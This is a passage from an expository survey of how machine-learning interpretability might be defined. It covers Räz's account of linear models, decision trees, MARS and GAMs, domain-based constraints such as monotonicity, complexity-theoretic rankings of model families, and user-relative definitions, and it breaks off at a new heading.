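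The usual algorithm for growing a tree tries every input and every cutoff, and keeps the split that leaves the smallest error when the average outcome on each side is used as the prediction. It then repeats the search within each side, and at the end merges leaves that add too little accuracy for their number. Every region therefore has a simple description, the tests on the path that leads to it. Regions drawn in other ways may not have such a description. For example, four rectangles inside a square can surround a fifth like the sails of a windmill. No tree with five leaves can describe that arrangement, because any straight cut across the whole square slices through one of the rectangles.

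A reader reads a tree from the top down, starting with the whole partition and ending with the scores. Someone who learns that applicants with three missed payments score 0.8 learns nothing about applicants with one. For Räz, these differences between trees and linear models amount to two paradigms of interpretability, in which linear models are interpretable because their formula is simple and trees because their partition is simple.

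He adds that trees are interpretable only if someone keeps them small, because a tree that grows without limit can fit any finite data set perfectly, whereas linear models overfit less. This difference seems weaker, since a linear model with as many inputs as there are records can usually fit the data perfectly too, and one with five hundred weights needs trimming as much as a large tree does.

*Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (2023) questions whether linear models are interpretable, because it is unclear what a weighted sum of quantities as different as temperature, blood pressure and tumour size could mean. It recommends paying more attention to trees and logical rules. One can reply that each weight converts its input into points of risk, and that whether the resulting score makes medical sense depends on the world, not on the function. Still, the objection reflects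 a real difference, since a tree compares blood pressure only with a cutoff for blood pressure and does not add it to tumour size.

### What the two families have in common

If linear models and small trees are both highly interpretable, then any property that high interpretability requires must belong to both. Räz considers the obvious mathematical candidates: linearity, smoothness, continuity and monotonicity. A model is monotone if raising an input either never lowers the output or never raises it. Linear models have all four properties, but small trees can lack them all. The bank's tree jumps from 0.5 to 0.2 as income passes 30, so it is not continuous, and therefore neither smooth nor linear. It is monotone, but another three-leaf tree that gave 0.5 to incomes below 30, 0.2 to incomes from 30 to 60, and 0.4 to anything higher would not be.

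This eliminates four candidates, but there are others. Räz does not discuss one of them, the number of flat pieces in the function's graph. A linear model has one piece and the bank's tree has three, so "few flat pieces" covers both, but it excludes some other models that are easy to understand. One example is a sum of ten curves, one for each of ten inputs, where each curve is straight except for a single bend. Each bend divides the input space in two, so the function has 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, flat pieces, yet ten small plots describe it completely. This example is consistent with Räz's conclusion, but that conclusion is still an inference from the failure of particular proposals, and someone may still find a property that fits all the easy cases.

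The two families share only constant functions, which return the same value for every input. A tree with m leaves can return at most m different scores, while a linear model with a non-zero weight returns infinitely many as the corresponding input varies. A function in both families must therefore have all its weights at zero. Räz calls constant functions maximally interpretable because they compress the data into one number, such as the average.

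This result depends on his restriction to inputs that vary continuously. The overlap is larger with yes/no inputs. A tree that splits once on a yes/no input x, returning 0.5 for yes and 0.2 for no, is also the linear model 0.2 + 0.3 × x, where x is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Every linear model with ten yes/no inputs is also a tree, but the tree needs 1,024 leaves if all the weights are non-zero. So the families may share many functions, but a function that is simple in one form can be very large in the other, as with the majority function earlier.

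### MARS and the price of a knot

MARS is a natural candidate for uniting the two paradigms, because Friedman (1991), in *Multivariate Adaptive Regression Splines*, started from the tree algorithm. He replaced the tree's steps with piecewise linear functions, which makes the model continuous. He also changed how the model grows. When a tree splits a region, two smaller regions replace it, and each usually depends on one more input than before, so interactions accumulate even if the inputs act separately. MARS keeps the old term when it adds new ones, so it can always return to that term and add the effect of another input on its own.

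The algorithm starts with a constant and adds terms built from mirrored pairs of bent lines, such as (income − 30)+ and (30 − income)+, where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The point where the lines bend, here 30, is called a knot. At each step, the algorithm tries every pair with a knot at a value in the data, multiplies it by each term already in the model, and adds the pair of products that reduces the error most. Multiplying by the constant adds an effect of one input, while multiplying by an existing bent line creates an interaction. No product may contain the same input twice.

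This continues up to a preset number of terms, which is deliberately too many. Then the algorithm prunes. It removes the term that contributes least to the fit, then the next, and so on, which produces a sequence of smaller and smaller models to choose from. Suppose the bank ends up with

score = 0.20 + 0.005 × (60 − income)+ + 0.05 × (missed − 1)+ + 0.002 × (30 − income)+ × (missed − 1)+ + 0.005 × (30 − income)+.

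This is hard to take in, but a reader can group the terms by the inputs they contain. Two terms depend only on income. Their sum falls by 0.01 for each extra thousand up to 30, falls by 0.005 for each extra thousand from 30 to 60, and is constant above 60. One term depends only on missed payments and adds 0.05 for each missed payment after the first. The remaining term depends on both inputs and raises the score only for applicants who earn less than 30 and have missed more than one payment.

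Statisticians call this regrouping an ANOVA decomposition, after the analysis of variance. Räz considers it the main reason MARS is interpretable. A reader can see which inputs act alone, which act in pairs and which the model does not use, and can plot the effects of single inputs and pairs.

To choose among the pruned models, MARS uses a score called generalised cross-validation. It is the model's average squared error on the training data divided by

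(1 − M/N)²,

where N is the number of records and M is the effective size of the model. The lowest score wins, so a larger M counts against a model. In the standard textbook version,

M = r + cK,

where r is the number of terms, K is the number of knots, and c is a constant that someone has to choose. Räz sees both paradigms in this sum. Long formulas are what make linear models complicated, and knots divide up the inputs much as a tree's splits do.

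The choice of c can reverse the order of two models. Suppose model A bends each of four inputs at one point and uses both lines of every pair, which gives it 9 terms (counting the constant) and 4 knots. Model B consists of a constant, two bent lines and two products of two bent lines, which gives it 5 terms and 6 different knots.

| | Terms | Knots | Effective size if c = 1 | Effective size if c = 3 |
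|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 4 | 13 | 21 |
| Model B | 5 | 6 | 11 | 23 |

If the two models fit the training data equally well, MARS selects B when c is 1 and A when c is 3, and they tie when c is 2. The ranking of two models can also reverse when c stays at 2 or above. Compared with a model that has 6 terms and 5 knots, A is larger at c = 2 (17 against 16) and smaller at c = 4 (25 against 26).

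Räz concludes that simplicity in MARS is a sum of two kinds of simplicity, and that no theory determines how to weigh them. However, the reversal between A and B doesn't occur under the original formula in Friedman's article, where the constant c multiplies the number of non-constant terms instead of the number of knots. Model A then has an effective size of 9 + 8c and model B has one of 5 + 4c, so B is smaller for any positive c. Whether MARS contains one kind of simplicity or two therefore depends on which version of the formula one uses.

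A more serious difficulty is that the constant has nothing to do with readers. It offsets overfitting, which can easily happen because the algorithm searches the data for the best knots. In Friedman's simulations, its best value was between 2 and 4, and accuracy barely changed within that range, so Räz is right that accuracy leaves some freedom in the choice. But the simulations did not test whether people find a knot harder to understand than a term. Adding the two counts together requires a weight for knots relative to terms. The usual weight comes from statistics, and one that reflected understanding would need evidence about how hard people find each to understand.

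### GAMs and the role of representation

GAMs generalise linear models in another way, by replacing the weights with curves of almost any smooth shape. To fit a GAM, a computer starts with rough guesses for all the curves. It fits the income curve to what the other curves leave unexplained, does the same for each of the other inputs in turn, and repeats the cycle until the curves stop changing. Since the inputs do not interact in the model, the plot of the income curve shows how a change in income affects any applicant's score, whatever their other inputs are.

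With both MARS models and GAMs, Räz says, the formula shows which parts the predictor has, and the reader then examines the parts one by one, mostly by plotting them. A GAM has no interactions, but its curves can be complicated, and a reader may only be able to follow them on the plot, whereas MARS allows interactions but builds its curves from straight stretches that are easy to describe in words. An automatically fitted GAM also keeps every input, however unimportant, while MARS keeps only those that help with prediction. A MARS model therefore contains more information about the data, though what it keeps depends partly on the constant c.

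Models read as formulas and models read as partitions overlap more than the family names suggest. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) discusses models that add up many trees with a single split each. Each tree depends on one input, so a reader can add together all the trees that split on income to get one stepped curve. Five hundred of these trees on ten inputs become ten plots, and the model is a GAM. With trees of depth two, the same procedure yields curves and pairwise interactions. Part of an input's own effect can then move into an interaction without changing any prediction, so the paper uses a "purification" algorithm to settle on one version.

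A person who reads five hundred trees as ten curves is applying the linear paradigm to a model made of trees. How the function is written matters more here than the model's family. This fits the details of Räz's analysis, which ties the interpretability of trees closely to their representation. It fits less well with the idea that interpretability belongs to families, and it might be more accurate to say that each type of representation is interpretable in its own way.

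### Four dimensions and no total

From the four families, Räz extracts four dimensions that affect interpretability:

- the number of inputs,
- the size of the model, such as the number of leaves or non-zero weights,
- the degree to which the effect of a single input departs from a straight line,
- the number of inputs that interact and the complexity of their interactions.

Other things being equal, less of each makes a predictor easier to understand. The dimensions overlap somewhat. A small tree may use only three of five hundred available inputs, and a reader can ignore the rest, so the number of available inputs may matter mainly because it tends to make models larger.

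But a model can do well on one dimension and badly on another. Suppose a bank approves a loan only if the applicant earns over 30, has missed fewer than two payments, has had the same job for a year and has never been bankrupt. A tree for this rule tests the four conditions in turn and has five leaves. The table compares it with three other small models.

| Model | Inputs | Size | Effect of a single input | Interactions |
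|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 10 | 10 weights | Straight line | None |
| Tree for the lending rule | 4 | 5 leaves | Step | Among all 4 inputs |
| GAM | 3 | 3 curves | Any smooth curve | None |
| MARS model | 5 | 6 terms | Bent line | One pair |

Räz rejects the view that interpretability ends where three or more inputs interact, because small trees are a counterexample. The view is motivated by plots, which can show the joint effect of two inputs but not easily that of more. In the lending rule, the effect of each input depends on all three others, which is as much interaction as four inputs can have, yet anyone can understand the rule from one sentence. Its interactions are a very simple sequence of yes/no decisions, and a criterion that considered only how many inputs interact would miss this.

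Predictors could be ordered without totalling the four dimensions. One predictor would count as at least as interpretable as another if it did no worse on any of them. This criterion is precise, and Räz's argument does not rule it out. It would place a five-leaf tree above a fifty-leaf tree that adds further splits to it. But it would leave every pair in the table unranked, and these are the comparisons a bank would want help with. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that ensembles of trees rank above ensembles of linear models, but it ranks them by how much computation it takes to answer certain questions about them.

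Philosophers have traditionally tried to define concepts by necessary and sufficient conditions. A threshold on a graded notion of interpretability would provide such conditions, but Räz points out that this requires a single scale and a principled cutoff.

Using a separate threshold for each dimension doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a predictor is interpretable if and only if it has at most ten inputs, at most twenty parts, at most one bend in each curve, and interactions between at most two inputs. The lending rule is interpretable but breaks the last condition, so the conditions aren't necessary. If the limit on interactions rises to four inputs, the rule qualifies, but so does a sum of twenty products of four bent lines each, which hardly anyone could follow, so the new conditions aren't sufficient. How much interaction a reader can cope with depends on the kind of interaction and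 on how complicated the rest of the model is, but the four limits are the same for every model.

Thresholds within a family are more workable. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) treats trees as interpretable if they are shallow and use few features and nodes. One could combine such conditions into a definition under which a predictor is interpretable if it is a tree with at most ten leaves, a linear model with at most ten weights, and so on. This would be precise, but every new family would need its own clause, and the definition would not explain why a ten-leaf tree and a ten-weight linear model both count as interpretable.

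Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, describes formal criteria for functional interpretability as "very hard, if not impossible" to specify, and adds that simplicity has no formal characterisation. Four case studies cannot establish the second claim, and Kolmogorov complexity is a formal characterisation of simplicity, whatever its faults. The cases do support the claim that the known formal measures, taken one at a time, conflict with clear judgements about which models people can read.

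### The analogy with mathematical proof

Räz disagrees with Lipton that this variety makes interpretability ill-defined, and with Krishnan that people should stop pursuing interpretability as a goal in itself. He compares interpretability to proof in mathematics. Different theorems need different methods of proof, but the criteria for an acceptable proof are clear, and it is comparatively easy to check whether a given proof meets them. Similarly, reading GAMs and reading trees require different tools, but it is clear in each case what the tools allow a reader to understand.

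The comparison with proofs leaves out the standard that different kinds of proof share. A proof by induction looks very different from a proof by contradiction, but in both, every step must follow from axioms, definitions or earlier results. If the analogy holds, a common standard should also apply to reading a linear model and reading a tree.

One candidate is the pattern Räz finds in his cases, in which the reader first takes in the form of a representation and then examines its parts through plots or other qualitative reasoning. But a reader could follow this procedure and still form false beliefs about the predictor. A better candidate is the ability to make correct what-if inferences, one of the tests of understanding he starts with. An officer who has read the linear model and one who has read the tree can both say what would happen if an applicant earned ten thousand more, and anyone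 can check their answers by running the models.

A standard of this kind would rank a tree against a linear model by the share of questions that officers answer correctly, so the two families would have a common measure, which Räz may not want. Perhaps the best way to reconcile this with his argument is to say that the same test could apply to every predictor, although no single property of predictors determines how well people will do on it. This would preserve most of what Räz says about the four dimensions, but for a given group of readers and set of questions, interpretability could be compared across families on one scale.

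The analogy also depends on which feature of proofs is compared with interpretability. Mathematicians agree much more about whether a proof is correct than about whether it explains why the theorem is true, and Räz himself notes that no theory of mathematical explanation is generally accepted. Interpretability seems closer to explanation than to correctness. A tree with fifty thousand leaves specifies its predictor perfectly, as a correct proof establishes its theorem, but the complaint is that nobody can grasp it. If the comparison is with explanation, the variety in interpretability is still no worse than what mathematicians live with, but the analogy no longer provides the clear criteria that made it reassuring.

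In the same chapter, Räz proposes that consensus in the scientific community, not individual opinion, determines what counts as graspable in science. He concedes that a community can disagree or be wrong. The proposal rules out purely private standards, which was one of his aims, but it provides a much weaker test than a method for checking proofs does. It also leaves open what to do when experts find a model clear but the people who have to use it do not.

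Räz's chapter extends the case for pluralism from predictors to machine learning in general, where people may want to understand a single prediction, a trained model or the success of a whole class of models. He hopes that there are a limited number of reasonable requests for explanation, each with a limited number of acceptable answers, but admits that nobody has identified them yet. His work on linear models, trees, MARS and GAMs can be seen as a start on one set of answers, since it specifies what counts as a good answer to "what does this predictor do?" for each of these four families.

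### Constraints from the domain

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also doubts that there can be an all-purpose definition, but in her view interpretability is a set of constraints that depend on the subject area instead of the model family. Leblanc, who follows her, gives examples of features that can make a predictor more interpretable. Its output may always rise with a certain input, it may base its predictions on similar past cases, or it may use relations that are complicated but well known, such as Newton's laws. A count of symbols does not capture the last feature well, because a physicist will recognise Newton's law of gravity at once but may struggle with an unfamiliar formula of the same length.

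Monotonicity is an example of a constraint that comes from the domain. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2015), in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, consider a model that estimates the price of a used car. If everything else stays the same, the price should never rise with mileage, but a model trained on a small, noisy sample may violate this rule in places. Their method lays a grid over the inputs, stores the model's output at each grid point, and interpolates in between. To enforce the rule, the training procedure compares neighbouring grid points and ensures that the one with higher mileage never has the higher price.

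With two grid points for each input, a model with sixteen inputs has 2^16, or 65,536, stored values. By any count of parts this is a complicated model, and nobody could take in the whole table. Still, without calculating anything, its users know something about how it treats every possible car, which is what De Regt asks of an intelligible theory. Gupta and colleagues describe monotonicity as a way to choose a "semantically simpler" function. In their case studies, where monotonicity suited the problem, it did not reduce accuracy.

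Monotonicity is easy to define formally, but the reason for requiring it comes from knowledge of used cars. The same requirement makes no sense for a model that predicts the risk of death from body temperature, since both high and low temperatures are dangerous. A supporter of Rudin's view can therefore use formal criteria, as long as each applies only where the subject matter justifies it.

Rudin's criteria, however, combine functional interpretability, or how well people can follow a predictor, with how well the predictor agrees with what they already believe about the world. A three-leaf tree in which a car's price rises after 200,000 kilometres is as easy to read as one in which it falls. A car dealer would think the first tree absurd but would know exactly what it predicts. Ease of understanding and agreement with prior beliefs are connected, because a dealer who expects prices to fall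 with distance has less to learn about a model that behaves as expected. But the direction of an effect is only a small part of the function, and two models in which price falls with distance could still give different prices for every car.

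## The view that interpretability is how hard it is to answer questions about a model

A loan officer who understands a predictor can answer what-if questions about it. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, turn this idea into a formal comparison by replacing the officer with a computer. They choose a question, such as how few changes to an application would reverse the bank's decision, and ask how much computation it takes to answer it for models in different families, like linear models and trees. The family that needs less computation is more interpretable with respect to that question. This resembles Harman's proposal to measure simplicity by the work it takes to use a hypothesis, except that the amount of work no longer depends on who does it.

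### Easy and hard problems

Computer scientists measure how hard a problem is by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input, here mainly the model. A problem is in the class P if some program always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. If that power is the square, doubling the model's size multiplies the work by about four. A program that has to try every combination of yes/no features is much slower on large models, because each extra feature doubles the work, and sixty features have more than a billion billion combinations.

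A yes/no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly. "Would changing three entries reverse this decision?" is in NP because anyone who knows the right three entries can change them and run the model. Finding those entries may take far longer. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast program for any one of them would give fast programs for all the others. Nobody has found such a program, and most researchers believe none exists. A problem is in coNP if every "no" has such a proof.

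Researchers believe that two other classes, Σ₂ᵖ and #P, contain even harder problems. The hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ would remain difficult even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step. #P contains counting problems, where the task is to find how many solutions there are instead of whether there is one.

Barceló and colleagues use these classes to define their criterion. Family A is strictly more interpretable than family B with respect to a question if answering the question for A is a problem in one class, answering it for B is at least as hard as every problem in a second class, and the first class is strictly contained in the second. Nobody has proved that these classes differ, so the rankings depend on the standard belief that they do.

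### Three questions about a prediction

Barceló and colleagues ask three main questions about classifiers with yes/no features and yes/no answers. The majority function on five features can illustrate all three. Suppose the first four features are true and the fifth is false, so the answer is yes.

The minimum change is the smallest number of features that must change to reverse the answer. Here it is two, because making two of the true features false leaves only two true.

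A sufficient set is a set of features whose values guarantee the answer, whatever values the other features take. The question is how small such a set can be. Any three true features guarantee a yes, but two are not enough, because the other three might all be false.

The last question asks how many ways of completing a partly known input lead to a yes. If one feature is true and four are unknown, there are 16 completions. The answer is no for the one completion in which none of the four is true and for the four completions in which exactly one is true. The other 11 give a yes.

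These answers are easy to find for five features. The table shows how hard the questions are for whole families of models, and how hard it is to check whether a given set of features is sufficient. The tree-like diagrams are free binary decision diagrams, which are decision trees whose branches may rejoin, as long as no path tests the same feature twice.

| Question | Tree-like diagrams | Linear threshold rules | Neural networks |
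|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a given set | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a linear threshold rule, a program can rank the features by how strongly each one pushes the weighted sum towards the current answer. It can then reverse the answer with the fewest changes by altering the strongest features first. It can also find a smallest sufficient set by keeping the strongest features and checking that the answer stays the same even if all the others take their least favourable values.

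Trees have no such ranking. Suppose a bank approves anyone who owns a home, and also anyone who has both a job and a clean credit record. Its tree checks for a job first, then checks the credit record of applicants who have one. It checks home ownership only for applicants who fail one of these checks. An applicant who meets all three conditions is approved on the path "job, clean record", which uses two features, even though owning a home, which that path never checks, would have been enough. A short reason can therefore be spread over many branches, and a large tree has too many sets of features to try them all.

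Counting completions, by contrast, is easier for trees than for threshold rules. A program can count the completions of a tree by working upwards from the leaves. For a threshold rule with unequal weights, it has to count the combinations of weights that reach the threshold, which is a version of the knapsack problem. Under this classification, counting is equally hard for threshold rules and neural networks, but Barceló and colleagues show that threshold rules are easier in two ways. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can count the completions of a threshold rule quickly, and even with arbitrary weights it can approximate the count efficiently. Under standard assumptions, neither is true of neural networks.

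Neural networks do badly by this measure because they can compute any logical formula. The usual kind of unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs, then returns the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With inputs of 0 or 1, a unit that computes x1 + x2 − 1 returns 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it acts as "and". A unit that computes 1 − x acts as "not". Answering a question about an arbitrary network can therefore require solving any logical puzzle that such units can express.

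Every question is harder to answer for neural networks than for tree-like diagrams, as most people would expect. But neither linear rules nor tree-like diagrams are easier overall, since finding a smallest sufficient set is easier for linear rules and counting is easier for diagrams. This fits Räz's view that the two families are interpretable in different ways. *Even-if Explanations* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2024) later added a question that is also harder for networks. It asks for the largest number of features that someone could change without changing the answer, as in "you would have been hired even if you had asked for part-time remote work". This problem is in P for linear rules and tree-like diagrams, and NP-complete for neural networks.

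### Depth and numbers

The hardness results for neural networks already apply to networks with a few layers, so the usual complexity classes don't separate shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues therefore use parameterised complexity, which describes how the work depends on one part of the problem, treated as a small number. In the minimum-change problem, that number is *k*, the number of changes allowed. Trying every set of *k* changes among *n* features takes roughly *n* to the power of *k* attempts, and problems are classified by how far a cleverer method could improve on this.

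On this finer scale, networks with 6 layers are strictly more interpretable than networks with 36 for questions about the minimum change. The result assumes that the grades differ, which nobody has proved, and that each weight has a limited number of digits. It also requires a large gap in depth, so it doesn't show that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 12. Still, it gives some formal support to the belief that depth makes networks harder to interpret.

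In an ensemble, several models vote on the answer. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* shows that questions that are easy to answer about one model can become hard to answer about an ensemble. The minimum-change question is in P for a single tree but NP-complete for an ensemble of trees, even when the trees are limited to a small fixed size. Each tree can check one short condition, and enough of them together can encode a long formula. Trees with a single yes/no split are too small for this, because a weighted vote among them is a linear threshold rule.

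Limiting the number of members in an ensemble makes questions about it easier to answer when the members are trees, but not when they are linear rules. Suppose one linear rule outputs yes when a weighted sum is at least 100, and another outputs yes when the same sum is at most 100. An ensemble that requires both to output yes will do so only when the sum is exactly 100. Checking whether it ever outputs yes therefore requires determining whether some of the weights add up to exactly 100, which is an NP-complete problem. Two linear models are thus enough to make the minimum change hard to find. With five, finding the smallest sufficient set becomes as hard as it is for neural networks.

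For a fixed number of trees, most of the questions remain in P, because a program can go through every combination of one leaf from each tree. But ten trees with 100 leaves each have 100^10 combinations, too many for any computer to go through one by one, so a question can be in P and still be impractical to answer this way.

The paper recommends a few deep trees over many shallow ones when interpretability matters. This advice is reasonable if a program will compute the explanations, but less convincing if a person will read the model. A person can add up five hundred one-split trees into ten curves but could hardly understand three trees with a thousand leaves each.

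### Questions about the whole model

Most of the questions so far concern single predictions. Barceló and colleagues note that their framework also allows questions about a whole model, and *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) analyzes such questions. A set of features is globally sufficient if their values determine the answer for every input. For the majority function on five features, only the full set is globally sufficient, because any one feature can change the answer when the other four are evenly split.

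The change of question rearranges the families. The table compares the difficulty of finding a smallest sufficient set in the two cases.

| Family | For one prediction | For the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-like diagrams | NP-complete | P |
| Linear threshold rules | P | coNP-complete |
| Neural networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

For trees and networks, the problem is easier for a whole model than for a single prediction because there are fewer candidates. A single prediction can have an enormous number of sufficient sets from which no feature can be removed, but a whole model has exactly one, made up of the features that affect the answer for at least one input. For a tree, a program can check a proposed set by comparing pairs of leaves with different answers. If two such leaves agree on every feature in the set, the set is not sufficient.

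For a linear rule, knowing the weights turns out not to be enough. Take four yes/no features, *a* to *d*, coded as 1 and 0, and a rule that says yes when

6a + 4b + 2c + d ≥ 6.

The feature *d* is redundant, even though its weight is 1. It could decide the answer only if the other terms added up to exactly 5, and they always add up to an even number. To detect redundancy in general, a program has to check whether any combination of the other weights falls into a particular gap, which is the same kind of problem that makes two voting linear rules hard. In the single-prediction version, the feature values are given, so each feature's contribution is known.

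Bassan and colleagues conclude that linear models lack global interpretability in this respect. On four of their five whole-model questions, linear models are in the same complexity class as neural networks. They have an advantage only on the fifth question, which is whether changing one particular feature would reverse the answer for every input. This result counts against using computational complexity to explain why linear models seem easier to understand as whole functions.

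However, the question may be the wrong one to ask. Someone who knows the weights 6, 4, 2 and 1 can say a great deal about the rule without noticing that *d* never matters. Knowing only that *a*, *b* and *c* are the relevant features isn't enough to say what the rule does with them.

The strict definition of sufficiency is also a weakness, because a single unusual input is enough to make a feature count as relevant. The sufficient set for a whole model therefore often contains nearly all the features. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) relax the definition. They draw one input at random, then a second that matches it on the features in the set, and measure how likely the model is to give both the same answer. The set is sufficient if this probability reaches a chosen threshold.

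For the majority function, with every input equally likely, the probability is 0.50 if no features are known, 0.57 with one, 0.64 with two, 0.72 with three, 0.81 with four and 1 with all five. If the required level is 0.7, three features are enough. Bassan and colleagues prove that adding a feature never lowers this average, whatever the model. A program can therefore start with all the features and remove them one at a time until any further removal would take the probability below the required level. If the inputs come from a fixed data set, this takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks.

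The method fails for single predictions because learning an extra feature can lower the probability. Suppose an applicant's first three features are true, the other two are false, and the answer is yes. A random input has a 1/2 chance of a yes, but if we learn only that the fourth feature is false, the chance falls to 5/16. For single predictions of neural networks, finding a set from which no feature can be removed is NP-hard, even with a fixed data set. This kind of explanation is easier to compute for the whole model than for one prediction.

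However, the guarantee covers only the data set. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example in which a classifier of handwritten digits reads sixteen blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks are enough to reproduce every prediction on 510 distinct test inputs, but fifteen are necessary over all 4^16 possible inputs, about 4.3 billion. Simas could establish this without checking every input because the classifier is a decision tree, so comparing its leaves was enough. This method isn't available for general circuits, for which even checking whether one input variable can be dropped is coNP-complete.

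Questions about a model could instead cover all realistic inputs and only those, since a bank doesn't care what its model does with a ten-year-old who has had the same job for twenty years. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) shows that the difficulty of answering them then depends on how hard it is to tell which inputs are realistic. If that takes a neural network, questions about a small, simple tree can become NP-hard, which changes the tree's place in the ranking even though the tree and its predictions are the same.

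### Small models and human readers

Complexity classes describe how the work grows as models get larger without limit, so we can learn almost nothing from them about one model of a given size. The majority function has only 32 possible inputs, and a laptop can answer any of the three questions about it instantly by trying every input, even if a neural network computes the function. The theory also doesn't distinguish a three-leaf tree from one with fifty thousand leaves, because both belong to the same family. It therefore orders families of models on one question at a time, but doesn't measure how interpretable the bank's own predictor is.

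Hardness in the worst case also doesn't mean that typical models are hard. Counting completions is #P-complete for linear threshold rules in general, but easy for majority, where all the weights are equal. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for the features of a model that determine how hard it is to interpret in practice. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) does this for GAM classifiers whose inputs take only a few possible values, showing that counting becomes feasible if one rounds the weights coarsely enough. This remedy is practical, because a bank could round its weights with little downside.

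Settling for approximate explanations is less reliable. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, prove that under certain assumptions even approximate answers to the minimum-change and even-if questions are hard to find. Asking only for short explanations does not always help either. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) shows that for models made of a set or list of if-then rules, finding a small change that alters the answer remains hard on the finer scale of parameterised complexity, even though their logic is fully visible.

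A deeper objection is that what is easy for a computer may not be easy for a person. The theory measures work relative to the size of the model, so a larger model is allowed more steps. An extreme case is a table that lists the answer for every possible input. A program can answer all three of Barceló's questions by going through the table repeatedly, and the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the table's length, so all three are in P. The table therefore does better than trees on sufficient sets and better than linear rules on counting. By this criterion, the lookup table, which was the earlier example of information without understanding, would be the most interpretable model.

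GAMs show a similar mismatch. If the inputs vary continuously, finding a smallest sufficient set for a prediction is in P when the curves are splines, which are smooth curves made of simple pieces. It is coNP-hard when small neural networks compute the curves, because this requires finding each curve's highest and lowest points. Yet the two models may look the same to a reader with a plot of each curve. The difference is real, since a plot could miss a narrow spike, but it has little to do with why people find GAMs easy to read.

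Supporters of the computational view can answer part of this objection. If no feasible computation can reliably answer a question about a large model, people with pencil and paper can't either. Hardness results therefore limit what anyone could understand, even though placing a problem in P doesn't show that people can solve it. On this reading, the lookup table is no counterexample, because a model can pass the computational test without being interpretable. But passing the test is then at most a necessary condition for interpretability, and only for questions that a person would need to answer exactly and for every model in the family.

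Barceló and colleagues present their work as a study of how well a formal notion matches common beliefs about which models are interpretable, and do not claim to have found the right definition. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* likewise separates "computational interpretability" from human understanding. This is a fair defence of the research, but it gives no reason to trust the formal notion over those beliefs when the two conflict. For example, most whole-model questions turn out to be as hard to answer for linear rules as for neural networks. One could conclude that linear models are less interpretable than people believe, or that these questions are a poor test of interpretability, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either conclusion.

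Barceló and colleagues also concede that their rankings depend on the questions they chose, and that a more robust definition could not depend on particular questions. Such a definition seems difficult to find, because different people need different answers. By this measure, a linear rule is better than a tree for an applicant who wants the shortest sufficient reason for a refusal, but the tree is better for a regulator who wants to confirm that gender never affects a decision.

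## The view that a definition must name who is to understand the model

Some researchers think that "this model is interpretable" is an incomplete claim until it specifies the user, and that a formal definition becomes possible once the formula includes the user. An applicant, a loan officer and a regulator ask different questions about the same predictor and differ in what they can follow. Readability also depends on the reader, which doesn't make it a confused idea. A novel in Finnish is easy for some people to read and impossible for others.

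### Formal measures as stand-ins for people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability by its audience, as the ability to explain or present a system in terms people can understand. They complain that researchers relied on knowing interpretability when they saw it, declaring a model family interpretable and then looking for the most accurate model in it. This leaves open whether all models in the family are equally interpretable, and how a model that uses few features compares in interpretability with one that uses few prototypes, or typical past cases.

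Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three ways of evaluating interpretability. In an application-grounded evaluation, experts do their real work with the system. Doctors might use it to diagnose patients, while researchers check whether their diagnoses improve and whether the system helps them as much as another person's explanation would. In a human-grounded evaluation, lay people do simpler tasks, such as choosing the better of two explanations, working out a model's output for a given input, or saying what would have to change to get a different output. A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal measure, such as the number of features, as a proxy for interpretability.

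In this scheme, a formal measure is only a proxy for human understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the measure or the model family, though they also allow it when a method is immature or such experiments would be unethical. Counting leaves is therefore a reasonable way to compare two decision trees if experiments have shown that people understand trees with fewer leaves better.

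The validation may not carry over to other users and tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected people's needs to vary with their expertise and available time, since a doctor at the bedside must understand a model quickly while a scientist can spend hours on it. They suggested compiling a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns, and people's performance in the cells. Statistical analysis might then reveal a few underlying factors that predict which methods suit which tasks. They admitted this would be expensive, because every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

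Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *TIP: Typifying the Interpretability of Procedures*, wrote the user into a formula. They call the user a target model, which may or may not be a human, and they define interpretability for procedures that give the target information. A procedure is δ-interpretable for a target if

error of the target with the procedure's help ≤ δ × error of the target alone.

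A smaller δ means a more interpretable procedure. Suppose a loan officer misjudges 20% of applicants without help and 15% after studying a summary of the bank's predictor. The summary is then 0.75-interpretable for this officer. A more experienced colleague may misjudge 10% with or without the summary, so δ is 1 for the colleague.

This accounts for differences between users, but it measures how much better the target does its job, not how well it understands the predictor. The officer could make fewer mistakes by deferring to the predictor in doubtful cases, without knowing what it would predict for the next applicant. If the target is a small decision tree that becomes more accurate with a neural network's help, δ falls even if nobody understands the network.

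### Predicting what the model will do

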